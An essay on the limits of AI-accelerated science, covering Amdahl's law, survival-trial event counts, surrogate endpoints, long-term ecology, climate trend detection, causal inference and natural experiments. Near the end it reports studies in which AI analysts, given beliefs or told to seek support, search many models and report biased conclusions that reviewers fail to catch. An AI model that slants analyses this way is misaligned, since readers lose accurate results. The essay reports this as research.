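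In November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Similar tools could find a faulty inference or an unsuitable statistical test in a medical paper, but they could not detect mislabelled samples unless the mistake left a trace in the data.

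In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) thinks that AI's results in mathematics have limited implications for other sciences. He compares mathematics to chess, since both follow formal rules, and says it was always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. This comparison understates how hard the achievement was. Lean's rules determine which proofs are valid, but not which lemmas are worth proving, and the Riemann proof seems to draw on large parts of modern number theory. Choosing lemmas from so much material is much closer to planning scientific research than to applying rules step by step.

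Frank's other argument, which is better, is that scientific progress usually starts with an experiment, and AI can help design one but can't know what a new one will reveal. Human scientists can't know this either, so the argument shows that there is a limit to what anyone can learn by thinking alone, but it doesn't show that AI would be worse than people at deciding what to try.

The pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic accepts that AI can now do top-level mathematics by itself. But *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) argues that biology is almost never held back by a lack of proofs, so better mathematics will not in itself drive it forward. Physics should benefit sooner because mathematics is a large part of the work.

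A famous proof can have little practical effect. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Engineers and forecasters already use computers to solve the equations approximately, and they know from experience where the approximations work.

Scientists explained the shortage in biology at China's Pujiang Innovation Forum on 13 September, a few days after OpenAI's announcement. According to a Chinese news report, *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？* (季, 2026), Stanford researcher Kejun Ying said that mathematical symbols can express nearly everything there is to know about a mathematical problem, whereas natural science depends on what people can measure. AlphaFold succeeded because the positions of a protein's atoms capture its structure, and biologists had recorded a great many of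 those positions.

Most of biology has no such complete description. Ying gave the example of a popular method that measures how active each gene is in a single cell at one moment. He compared giving an AI such data to giving it the number of times each letter appears in a book instead of the text. No amount of reasoning could recover the story from those counts. If he is right, a new way of measuring what happens inside living cells might help biology more than a much better AI would.

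AI might help to invent the new method. Amodei argues that new tools account for much of the progress in biology, and inventing them takes reasoning as well as laboratory work. But the mathematical results don't show how good AI would be at inventing tools. Alpöge and Claude didn't need to design an instrument, and their problem had been stated precisely more than a century earlier.

Linfeng Zhang, founder of DP Technology, wants to bring the rest of science closer to mathematics. He told the forum that AI gets too little feedback from the physical world, and that this feedback is slow and uneven in quality. He called for automated laboratories and a formal language that would do for scientific reasoning what Lean does for proofs. He acknowledged that the language would have to handle probabilities, because scientific conclusions are seldom certain. It could check that a conclusion follows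 from the data, but someone would still have to collect the data.

Luong and the sceptics are mostly right about different things. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can plan a long argument, connect distant areas of knowledge and recover from failed attempts. Raju's problems suggest that much of this ability works without a proof assistant. A forecaster who expected AI to take decades to reason as well as a good biologist should now expect it sooner. Neuroskeptic recalls that only weeks before the Riemann proof, experts were discussing whether AI might manage it by 2050. But none of these results should change estimates of how long cells take to grow or how much a given measurement reveals.

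At the forum, Yajie Zhao of Changping Laboratory said that the life sciences will have had their AI breakthrough when deaths from malignant tumours fall by an order of magnitude. That is a good test of whether AI has transformed medicine, but the result would come very late, since patients would have to receive the new treatments and then survive for years. The success rate of AI's designs in laboratory tests would show progress sooner. If it rose from one protein in nine to one in two, biologists would need far fewer tests for each success, though each test would still take as long as before.

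## How far nature sets the pace in medicine, ecology and climate science

No matter how quickly an AI plans a study, it still has to wait for patients to respond to a treatment or for a forest to grow back. Researchers can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much this waiting limits the gains from faster work.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part limits the speed of the whole. In research, the remaining part is the waiting. If waiting takes up a fraction w of a project and AI makes everything else s times faster, the project's speed-up is:

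1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The ten-year drug project with a six-year trial, described earlier, could therefore go at most 1.67 times as fast. If AI did the other four years of work 20 times faster, in about ten weeks, the project would already go 1.61 times as fast. Cutting the trial from six years to five would raise the limit to 2, so once AI is fast, shortening the trial speeds up the project more than making AI even faster.

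The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it overstates the gain from speeding up a step that runs alongside a longer one. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to hardware design, points out that a project's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before. If a student analyses last year's soil samples while this year's grass is growing, an AI that did her analysis instantly wouldn't finish the project any sooner.

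It can also make AI look less useful than it is, because people with faster tools can take on more projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions this point, which John Gustafson made in reply to Amdahl in 1988. A laboratory that ran a hundred six-year projects side by side would get a hundred results after six years instead of one. The pace of discovery would be a hundred times higher, but nobody would get any particular answer sooner. Running a hundred clinical trials would also take roughly a hundred times as many patients as running one.

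### Waiting for events in a clinical trial

Many trials, called survival trials, measure how long patients go before an "event" such as a heart attack or death. Researchers wait until there have been enough events to tell whether the treatment makes a difference.

The usual measure of the difference is the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that treatment cuts the rate by a quarter. With equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the number of events needed is:

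d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

Here z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the researchers accept, and z₂ on the chance they want of detecting a real effect. For a 5 per cent two-sided risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.84. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, so d is 4 × 2.80² / 0.288², or about 380.

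The number of events a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the drug's effect. Testing a drug that halved the risk would take only about 65 events, but testing one that cut it by 5 per cent would take about 12,000.

Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* stresses that the formula for the required number of events does not include the length of the trial, so researchers can reach that number sooner by enrolling more people. Suppose that 2 per cent of untreated patients and 1.5 per cent of treated patients have a heart attack each year, and that everyone joins the trial on the same day.

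| Patients | Approximate time to reach 380 events |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.3 years |
| 10,000 | 2.2 years |
| 20,000 | 1.1 years |
| 40,000 | 6.5 months |

A real trial gives similar figures. Researchers randomly assigned 12,257 people with clogged arteries or diabetes to the cholesterol drug evolocumab or a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). The college's summary, *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025), gives a median follow-up of 4.6 years. In that time, 336 people on evolocumab and 443 on placebo had a heart attack or ischaemic stroke or died of coronary heart disease, a hazard ratio of 0.75. At that rate, the trial would have passed 380 events after a little over two years, but its estimate of the benefit would have been less precise.

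Researchers can also choose sicker patients. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) works through a heart failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, which needs 1,156 events. About 54 per cent of the patients would die or go into hospital during follow-up, so roughly 2,100 patients would be enough. But the result may not apply to healthier people.

Enrolling more patients doesn't help if the treatment takes years to start working. Suppose a drug slowly clears the arteries but prevents no heart attacks in its first two years. The trial with 40,000 patients would reach 380 events within six months, but the two groups would have had heart attacks at the same rate, and the researchers would probably conclude that the drug was useless. They would have to wait more than two years to see a benefit.

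Even a short delay before a treatment starts to work makes its benefit harder to detect. In an example from *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (2019), a trial with 258 events has 90 per cent power if the treatment works at once. If the benefit starts two months late, power falls to 67 per cent, and the trial would need 82 per cent more patients to compensate. Cancer drugs that act through the immune system often have such a delay. *Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology* (2020) advises trial designers to enrol more patients or follow them for longer. Enrolling more patients can compensate for a delay that is short compared with the trial, but it can't help if the benefit starts only after the trial ends.

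### Measuring something that changes sooner

Doctors can sometimes avoid a long wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, which changes within weeks, can stand in for strokes. A treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, and a marker that is merely associated with the disease may not do this.

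Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and a surrogate outcome correctly predicted that the vaccine against it would prevent the cancer. The cancer usually takes more than a decade to develop after infection, but precancerous lesions appear much sooner. Trials showed that the vaccine prevented those lesions, and the United States approved it in 2006. As late as 2020, the abstract of *HPV Vaccination and the Risk of Invasive Cervical Cancer* (Lei, 2020) noted that data on the cancer itself were lacking.

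Jiayao Lei and her colleagues supplied some of those data with Swedish records on nearly 1.7 million women over 11 years. The National Cancer Institute reports that cervical cancer was nearly 90 per cent less common among those vaccinated before age 17. A later Cochrane review of 225 studies found a reduction of around 80 per cent for vaccination by age 16. This evidence comes largely from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated populations. Henschke, Bergman and Buckley (2025) explain in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* that randomised trials have trouble measuring rare, late outcomes. But the effect is very large and agrees with the earlier results on lesions. Waiting for the cancer data before approving the vaccine would have left girls unprotected for 14 years.

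Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), was a misleading surrogate. It is a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood whose level is mostly inherited. People born with high levels have more heart disease, so drug companies hoped that lowering the level would prevent heart attacks. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an earlier model in which a large reduction sustained for five years might prevent about a fifth of cardiovascular events, although the estimate was imprecise.

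Novartis tested the idea with a drug called pelacarsen in more than 8,000 patients. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports that within 12 months, Lp(a) had fallen by 78.4 per cent in patients on the drug and 3.2 per cent in those on placebo. But over a median of 4.7 years, 511 patients on the drug and 503 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event (hazard ratio 1.02). A regulator relying on the 12-month blood tests would have approved a drug that did not reduce these events.

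The trial doesn't show that Lp(a) is harmless. About 35 per cent of patients on pelacarsen stopped treatment early, compared with 18 per cent on placebo, and most participants were already on strong cholesterol drugs. The investigators also suggest that a few years of low Lp(a) may not give the same benefit as low levels from birth. If so, the benefit may take decades to appear, and a much larger trial of the same length would have failed too.

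LDL cholesterol, which evolocumab lowers, has a much better record as a surrogate, but doctors trust it because many long trials have confirmed it. Once a surrogate has been confirmed this way, later researchers can use it to run shorter trials. AI may find promising surrogates quickly by searching patient records, but each one will need at least some trials that run long enough to compare it with the real outcome. Even then, doctors will have to be careful about relying on it for a new kind of drug.

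### What grasslands did after ten years

Ecologists have fewer shortcuts. In 1856, John Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert started the Park Grass experiment at Rothamsted, England, to find out which fertilisers gave the most hay. Within a few years, the fertilisers had changed which plants grew there. Today some unfertilised plots have more than 30 species, while some given large amounts of ammonium fertiliser have only two or three.

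Other results took much longer. By the 1970s, researchers had found that sweet vernal grass had evolved differently on neighbouring plots, so that plants from acid soil grew better in acid soil. In 2015, Jonathan Storkey and colleagues reported that the number of species had risen again on plots that no longer received nitrogen fertiliser, as nitrogen pollution from the air declined. Lawes and Gilbert could not have planned to study this recovery, because most of the pollution came after their deaths.

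The US National Science Foundation set up its Long Term Ecological Research network in 1980 to study questions that take longer to answer than an ordinary grant lasts. An experiment at one of its sites, Cedar Creek in Minnesota, shows what a shorter study can miss. Peter Reich and colleagues gave plots of grass extra carbon dioxide for 20 years. Theory predicted that "C3" grasses, which include many cool-season species, would benefit more than "C4" grasses, which use a different form of photosynthesis and mostly grow in warm conditions. The results matched this prediction for the first 12 years, but over the next eight the pattern reversed and the C4 grasses benefited instead.

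In 1991, Jerry Melillo and colleagues began heating patches of soil by 5°C at Harvard Forest, another site in the network. The soil lost carbon for about ten years. The losses then stopped, apparently for good, but resumed several years later.

More plots would not have revealed either result sooner. Measuring a thousand plots in the first year would give a very precise picture of that year but no information about the thirteenth. An AI that perfectly analysed the first 12 years of data from Cedar Creek would have found strong support for a prediction that soon failed.

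However, Reich and colleagues linked the reversal to changes in how much nitrogen the soil supplied to the two kinds of grass, and an AI with a model that included this process might have foreseen the possibility. Researchers would still have had to run the experiment to test the model, but they would have known what to measure from the beginning.

Ecologists can also compare places of different ages. To study how a forest recovers from fire, they can visit stands that burned 5, 20 and 60 years ago instead of watching one stand for 60 years. This works if the stands differ only in age, but often they don't, because the climate, the deer population and the fires have changed. Old samples are more reliable where they exist. Rothamsted has stored hay and soil since the nineteenth century, and chemists can now measure things in them that nobody could measure at the time. AI could greatly speed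 up the analysis of such samples, but it can't create an archive for a site where nobody kept any.

### How long a trend takes to emerge

In climate science the difficulty is to distinguish a slow change from ordinary variation in the weather. The standard formula for the time this takes comes from Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*. With monthly data, the number of years needed is:

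n = [(3.3σ / |b|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here b is the trend per year, σ is the typical size of the monthly variation around it with the seasonal cycle removed, and φ is the correlation between one month's variation and the next month's. The 3.3 corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of detecting the trend at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Suppose ultraviolet radiation at a site is rising by 0.5 per cent a year, its monthly variation is 10 per cent, and φ is 0.5:

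1. The ratio 3.3 × 10 / 0.5 is 66.
2. The square root of 1.5 / 0.5 is 1.73, and 66 × 1.73 is about 114.
3. Raising 114 to the power 2/3 gives about 23.5 years.

If each month's variation were unrelated to the last, the answer would be about 16 years. Correlation between months adds seven years because a run of high months can look like the start of a trend. It also limits the benefit of measuring more often. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that 40 years of monthly climate data, or 480 measurements, can contain only as much information as 25 to 50 independent ones.

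Small trends take much longer to detect: if the radiation were rising by only 0.1 per cent a year, scientists would need about 69 years of data. Stopping early can even make a trend appear to run in the wrong direction. The global temperature record since 1850 shows clear warming, but it includes stretches of 10 to 15 years in which temperatures fell, according to the Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis*.

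Scientists can still do a lot to shorten the wait. Halving the variation in the example would cut the wait to about 15 years. This is possible where the variation comes from a poor instrument or from something scientists can measure and subtract. Oehlert (1994), in *The Ability of Wet Deposition Networks to Detect Temporal Trends*, found that adjusting for the amount of rain made changes in sulphate, a cause of acid rain, much easier to detect. AI is well suited to finding such adjustments.

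Detection time also depends on the site. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a surface ozone trend of 5 per cent a decade would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and about 56 in Samoa. But the best site for one measurement may be a poor one for another, and a site with little variation may also have a smaller trend.

Bad management can add years to the wait. If somebody replaces an instrument halfway through and the new one reads slightly higher or lower by an unknown amount, the wait grows by more than half. Running both instruments side by side for a while avoids most of that delay. An AI in charge of a monitoring network could make sure this happened every time, though careful people can already do that.

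Even with perfect instruments, some variation would remain because the weather itself varies. Scientists can subtract the variation they understand, but after that only more years of observations will help.

### Which waits can be shortened

The waits in these fields have different causes, so different remedies work for them.

| What researchers are waiting for | What can shorten the wait | What remains |
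|---|---|---|
| Enough heart attacks to compare two groups | More patients, or patients at higher risk | Any delay before the treatment starts to work |
| A disease that develops over decades | A surrogate with a good record | The risk that it fails for a new treatment |
| Many generations of breeding or evolution | A species that reproduces faster | Whether the result holds in the slower species |
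| A trend hidden by variable weather | Better instruments, sites and adjustments | Variation that nobody can explain |
| A grassland's response in its thirteenth year | Sites of different ages, or old samples | The 13 years, if neither exists |

Studying organisms that reproduce quickly can save a lot of time. Richard Lenski has studied evolution since 1988 in bacteria that go through more than six generations a day. After about 31,500 generations, one of his 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which this species normally can't do. That took about 15 years, while the same number of human generations would take nearly 800,000 years.

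But a short-lived organism is also a kind of surrogate. A mouse lives only two or three years, so researchers can test whether a drug extends its life, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Researchers can only find out whether the drug extends human life by giving it to people and waiting.

Crops are an intermediate case. Under artificial light, plant breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat in a year. But a field test of drought resistance has to run for one or more growing seasons in a range of climates, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Researchers can use many fields at once and fit in two seasons a year by planting in both hemispheres. An attempt to alter the climate itself can't be tested on more subjects, even in principle, because there is only one planet.

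### Needing fewer waits

The best counterargument is that AI could make some long studies unnecessary, even if it can't shorten them. Most drug trials test drugs that turn out not to work well enough. Suppose a field can run only one six-year trial at a time, and one drug in ten works. Finding a good drug will take 60 years on average. If better theory raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to 12 years, though each trial would still last six. Even with perfect predictions, the search would take at least six years if doctors still insisted on one trial to confirm the result.

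Better planning can help in a similar way. As in the earlier example, four well-chosen experiments can be enough to find the one true hypothesis among 16. If each takes an ecologist three years, running all four in sequence would take 12. If she could design them all in advance, so that their combined results pointed to a single hypothesis, she could run them at the same time and finish in three years. When experiments take years, it is worth doing more of the thinking before they start, and AI reduces the effort this takes.

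It is uncertain how much of this can come from AI. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) projects that discovery could become 100 times faster, with years of work on drug candidates compressed into weeks. The savings come mainly from removing delays while people analyse results, plan the next step and book equipment. Automated laboratories could well save most of that time, but they would not shorten the natural wait. By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold gain is therefore possible only where the natural wait is less than 1 per cent of the original total time. That may be true of some chemistry, but not of a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

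Tomašev and colleagues (2026) make a more modest proposal, that ideas which pass a computer test should go on to small studies before full-scale ones. This would save the most time if AI could predict which treatments will fail. The agents that Tu and colleagues (2026) tested did better than chance at predicting the results of unpublished experiments, but these were mostly laboratory experiments. Predicting what a drug will do to a person over five years is harder, and there are far fewer completed trials to learn from than there are chemical reactions.

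The two heart trials show how much predictions depend on the quality of the theory. In 2025, evolocumab reduced heart attacks and strokes roughly as decades of research on LDL cholesterol would suggest. In 2026, pelacarsen failed despite genetic evidence that had persuaded many experts. Campbell quotes the trial's senior author, Steven Nissen, calling the result "unexpected and surprising to the medical community". An AI trained on the same literature might well have expected the drug to work too.

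The pelacarsen trial also gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Researchers took more than two and a half years to enrol the patients, and the trial lasted nearly seven. If everyone had joined on the first day, the same number of heart attacks and strokes would have taken a little under five years to accumulate, so perfect recruitment would have saved about two years. An AI that could reliably predict the failure would have saved nearly seven years and freed more than 8,000 patients for a trial of something better. But doctors would have no reason to trust such a prediction until the AI had been right about many other trials, and they would have had to wait for those results.

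## Sciences that can observe but not experiment

Doctors can test whether a drug prevents heart attacks by running a trial and waiting for the results. In observational sciences such as astronomy and palaeontology, the experiment that would settle a question often can't be run, even by a more intelligent researcher. The same is true of macroeconomics and much of epidemiology. No central bank would cause a recession for research, and nobody would let epidemiologists randomly assign people to smoke.

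Two imaginary worlds show what is lost. Each contains two quantities, X and Y, which are always either 0 or 1.

- **Hidden coin.** A coin that nobody can see sets both quantities. Heads makes X and Y both 1, and tails makes them both 0.
- **Cause and effect.** X is itself a coin flip, and Y copies X.

An observer in either world finds that X and Y are both 1 half the time and both 0 the other half. However many of these observations it had, even an AI with unlimited computing power could not work out which world it was in. But if somebody steps in and sets X to 1, Y is always 1 in the world of cause and effect. In the other world the hidden coin still decides Y, so Y is 1 only half the time.

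Macroeconomists face a messier version of this problem because central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together. Records of rates and inflation alone don't show how much inflation there would have been if the banks had left rates unchanged.

### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation:

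1. **Seeing.** How common is Y among cases where X happened to be 1?
2. **Doing.** How common would Y be if somebody set X to 1?
3. **Imagining.** In a case where X was 1 and Y followed, would Y have happened without X?

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and nearly all of them also have high blood pressure. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest. Doctors mostly give it to people with high blood pressure, who happen to be the ones it helps.

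The drug lowers survival, since 25 per cent of patients would survive if doctors gave it to everyone and 40 per cent if they gave it to nobody. Yet it looks excellent in the observed data, where 74 per cent of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. On the third level are questions about what would have happened to the untreated patients who died. Only about 2 per cent of them would have lived if they had taken the drug, but no experiment could show this directly, because nobody can treat the same patients again.

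Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every possible system (the chance of picking an exception at random is zero), the facts on one level don't determine the answers to all the questions on the level above. The gap between seeing and doing has no exceptions. For any system whose variables are related, one can construct another that produces the same observations, but in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed ones and none of these affects any other. This generalizes the hidden coin example. Extra time, computing power or data of the same kind can't remove the limit, because it comes from the kind of information available.

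Researchers can still learn about causes from observation, but the theorem means they have to add assumptions. Suppose a researcher knows that the doctors in the example chose treatments by blood pressure and chance alone. She can then compare the treatments among patients with the same blood pressure, and weight each group's result by how common the group is.

| Group | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
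|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76% | 2% | 31% |
| **Weighted average** | | **25%** | **40%** |

The averages match what would happen if doctors treated everyone or nobody, so the researcher has worked out the effect of an intervention from observational records. But she can't confirm her assumption from those records. If the doctors also considered how ill each patient looked, the same calculation could give a wrong answer.

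Researchers often draw their assumptions as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows they leave out are the important claims, because each one rules out an influence. Sometimes scientists know the mechanism and can calculate what an intervention would do. Astronomers are much better placed to do this than macroeconomists. Nobody can move a planet to see what happens, but physicists have tested the law of gravity in many other ways. Macroeconomists have no equally reliable laws of how people spend and save.

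### Borrowed experiments

When researchers can't assign treatments themselves, they look for a natural experiment, a case where something else assigned them more or less arbitrarily. From 2005 to 2007, for example, the US financial regulator relaxed its rules on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a third of the stocks in a large index. Economists have since used this change to study many outcomes that the regulator wasn't investigating.

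Researchers can analyse such cases in several ways. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In a regression discontinuity study, they compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as companies that barely qualified for a share index and those that barely missed it.

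An instrumental variable shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The American draft lottery during the Vietnam War is a well-known example. Suppose (the figures are invented) that men with unlucky numbers were 20 percentage points more likely to serve, and later earned $400 a year less on average. If the lottery affected earnings only through military service, then the men who served because of the lottery lost an average of $400 / 0.2, or $2,000, a year by serving. But if some men stayed at university to avoid the draft, the lottery also affected earnings through education, and this estimate is wrong.

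An instrument, something that occasionally changes X without affecting the hidden coin, would also distinguish the two imaginary worlds. Y would change in response only in the world where X causes Y.

AI could search laws, regulations and archives for unnoticed natural experiments, but it can't create good ones, and economists already reuse the ones they have. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to re-examine 324 papers that draw on just 13 natural experiments. The agents tried to reproduce each paper's main result, then repeated the analysis with other defensible choices, such as a different sample, outcome measure or statistical method. They ran 62,409 analyses in all.

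The agents reproduced 42 per cent of the main results that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 68 per cent of the alternative analyses agreed with the published direction, but only 25 per cent did so with a p-value below 0.10. Claims from regression discontinuity studies held up better than those from difference-in-differences studies.

These figures probably make the literature look somewhat worse than it is. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild nearly all the datasets, sometimes from substitute sources. Gao and Xiao also point out that a true effect can lose statistical significance when an analysis adds noise. Even so, a natural experiment doesn't settle a question the way a checked proof does.

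### Trials rebuilt from insurance records

Unlike researchers in most observational sciences, epidemiologists can sometimes compare an observational study with a real experiment on the same question. In an emulated trial, they write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which treatments to compare and what to measure. They then look for patients in existing records who fit the description.

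The RCT-DUPLICATE project used records from three US insurance databases to emulate 32 drug trials (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The researchers matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each plan before the analysis.

In the LEADER trial, a diabetes drug reduced the rate of major cardiovascular events by 13 per cent. A simple comparison of patients in the insurance records suggested a reduction of 43 per cent, but matching the patients brought this down to 18 per cent, close to the trial's figure. Matching didn't always work. In IMPACT, a trial of inhaled treatments for chronic lung disease, the treatment reduced flare-ups by 15 per cent, but the matched records suggested a 13 per cent increase.

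RCT-DUPLICATE's researchers chose trials that seemed suitable for insurance data, so the project's results may be better than usual. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a broader set of 106 pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE.

| Set of emulated trials | Pairs | Correlation with the real trials | Pairs that differed by no more than chance could explain |
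|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closely emulated | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, the rest | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, closely emulated | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

Observational studies can evidently come close to a trial's results when the records contain the necessary information. The figure of 0.93 is probably too high, because the researchers decided what counted as close emulation after seeing the results. A later analysis traced much of the disagreement between the studies and the trials to three features of the trials: some started treatment in hospital, some made patients stop an earlier medicine on joining, and some tested drugs that took time to work. Better analysis can't solve the first problem, because insurance records don't show treatment given in hospital.

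The researchers finished two of the emulations before the trial results came out, so these were real predictions. Both agreed with their trials, but one was an easy test because the trial was so imprecise that its result was compatible with anything from a 41 per cent reduction in risk to almost a tripling.

An AI could learn which observational methods to trust by analysing the records first and then comparing its estimate with the result of a completed trial. But 106 pairs provide far less feedback than an AI can get from a proof assistant. Researchers also most need observational methods for questions that can't be tested in a trial, and this approach can't check an AI's answers to those.

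### The trace that decides

Palaeontologists and geologists mostly ask what happened in a particular case, such as why the dinosaurs died out. In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that such work is not inferior just because nobody can repeat it in a laboratory. Her 2012 essay for the science-education site SERC describes how historical scientists propose rival explanations for the traces they have, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

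She argues that this works because of an asymmetry in time. An event usually leaves many traces, and a few of them can be enough to show that it happened. A detective doesn't need every piece of glass to know that a window broke. Predicting the future is harder because something may stop a cause, such as a thrown stone, from having its usual effect.

The extinction of the dinosaurs fits her account well. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Other researchers later found quartz grains with damage typical of a violent impact, and by 1991 had identified a huge buried crater in Mexico of about the right age. Together these traces were strong evidence that an asteroid had struck, but weaker evidence that it was the only cause of the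 extinction, because enormous volcanic eruptions occurred in India at around the same time.

In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), Derek Turner objects that Cleland's optimism doesn't follow from the asymmetry. Even when an event leaves many traces, researchers may be unable to tell which of two stories about it is true, for example because the one layer of rock that would distinguish them has eroded away. In *Historical geology* (2013), he accepts that her description fits much of the field but says some important research doesn't involve looking for a smoking gun.

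AI should be good at much of this work. It could deduce what each rival explanation implies, then search millions of museum records or telescope images for evidence that would distinguish between them. That could make old collections far more valuable. But if the evidence is still in the ground, somebody has to dig it up, and if it no longer exists, the question may never be settled.

### Same data, different answers

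Researchers have begun to test how AI agents analyse observational data on their own, and the agents often disagree with one another, as people do. In one well-known project, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a significant effect and nine didn't.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. They fixed the quantity to estimate and used another AI to reject invalid analyses, which removed about a third of the runs. The remaining runs still produced conflicting results. Some analysts found that people who watched more television news tended to have policy views that matched their ideology more closely, while others found the opposite.

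Sometimes the disagreement is less serious. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran six models a total of 480 times on the same task, using records of government appointments in Canada. The estimated trends differed in size and even direction, including between runs with identical settings. But most runs found no statistically significant relationship, so their conclusions were largely the same.

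Some disagreements come from an ambiguous question. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, asked 150 agents to test six hypotheses about trading in a large American share fund. When the agents tested whether trading volume had changed, the middle half of their estimates spanned nearly 11 percentage points a year. Almost all of the variation came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares, so specifying which to count would have removed most of the disagreement.

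Written reviews from other AI agents hardly reduced the spread in that experiment. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mainly because the agents copied those reports. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In the world with the hidden coin, a thousand agents would all report that X and Y match perfectly, but none would know what happens when somebody sets X to 1.

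A greater worry is that people can steer an agent's conclusions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to be rigorous, and each tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

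Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief made a modest difference, but telling agents to look for supporting evidence made a large one. The amount of searching may explain why the results differ. In Miao and colleagues' study, opposing agents got almost identical results in the first of ten rounds of modelling, and the gap grew as they tried more models.

Reviewers couldn't reliably catch this by reading the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78 per cent of a sample. The problem was how the agent had chosen each analysis, which could be reasonable by itself. An analysis takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.68, so almost anyone can now search for a preferred result.

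When analyses take little effort, a remedy also becomes possible. Miao and colleagues propose using many agents to map the plausible analyses, then reporting how extreme the published result is among them. The map may be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the analytical choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered didn't fit their fixed list. An outlier can also be correct, as it would be if only one analyst of the invented drug remembered to separate patients by blood pressure.

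Most of these tests used models from late 2025 or early 2026, and newer models probably make fewer outright mistakes. That improvement would help less when several choices are defensible, and not at all when the problem is a cause that nobody measured.

### Easy to automate, hard to check

In one respect, sciences that work from records should be among the easiest empirical fields to automate. An AI needs no cell cultures or laboratory robots to study a recession or emulate a trial, and it can work through archives too large for any person to read. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents finished in about 25 hours at a cost of $1,558, while the comparable project with 164 human teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

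The advantage is smaller for palaeontologists, who need new fossils, and for astronomers, who need new instruments. Tomašev and colleagues note that the largest facilities in physics and astrophysics take years to build. They recommend that AI scientists use existing data to discard weak hypotheses before anyone pays for an experiment.

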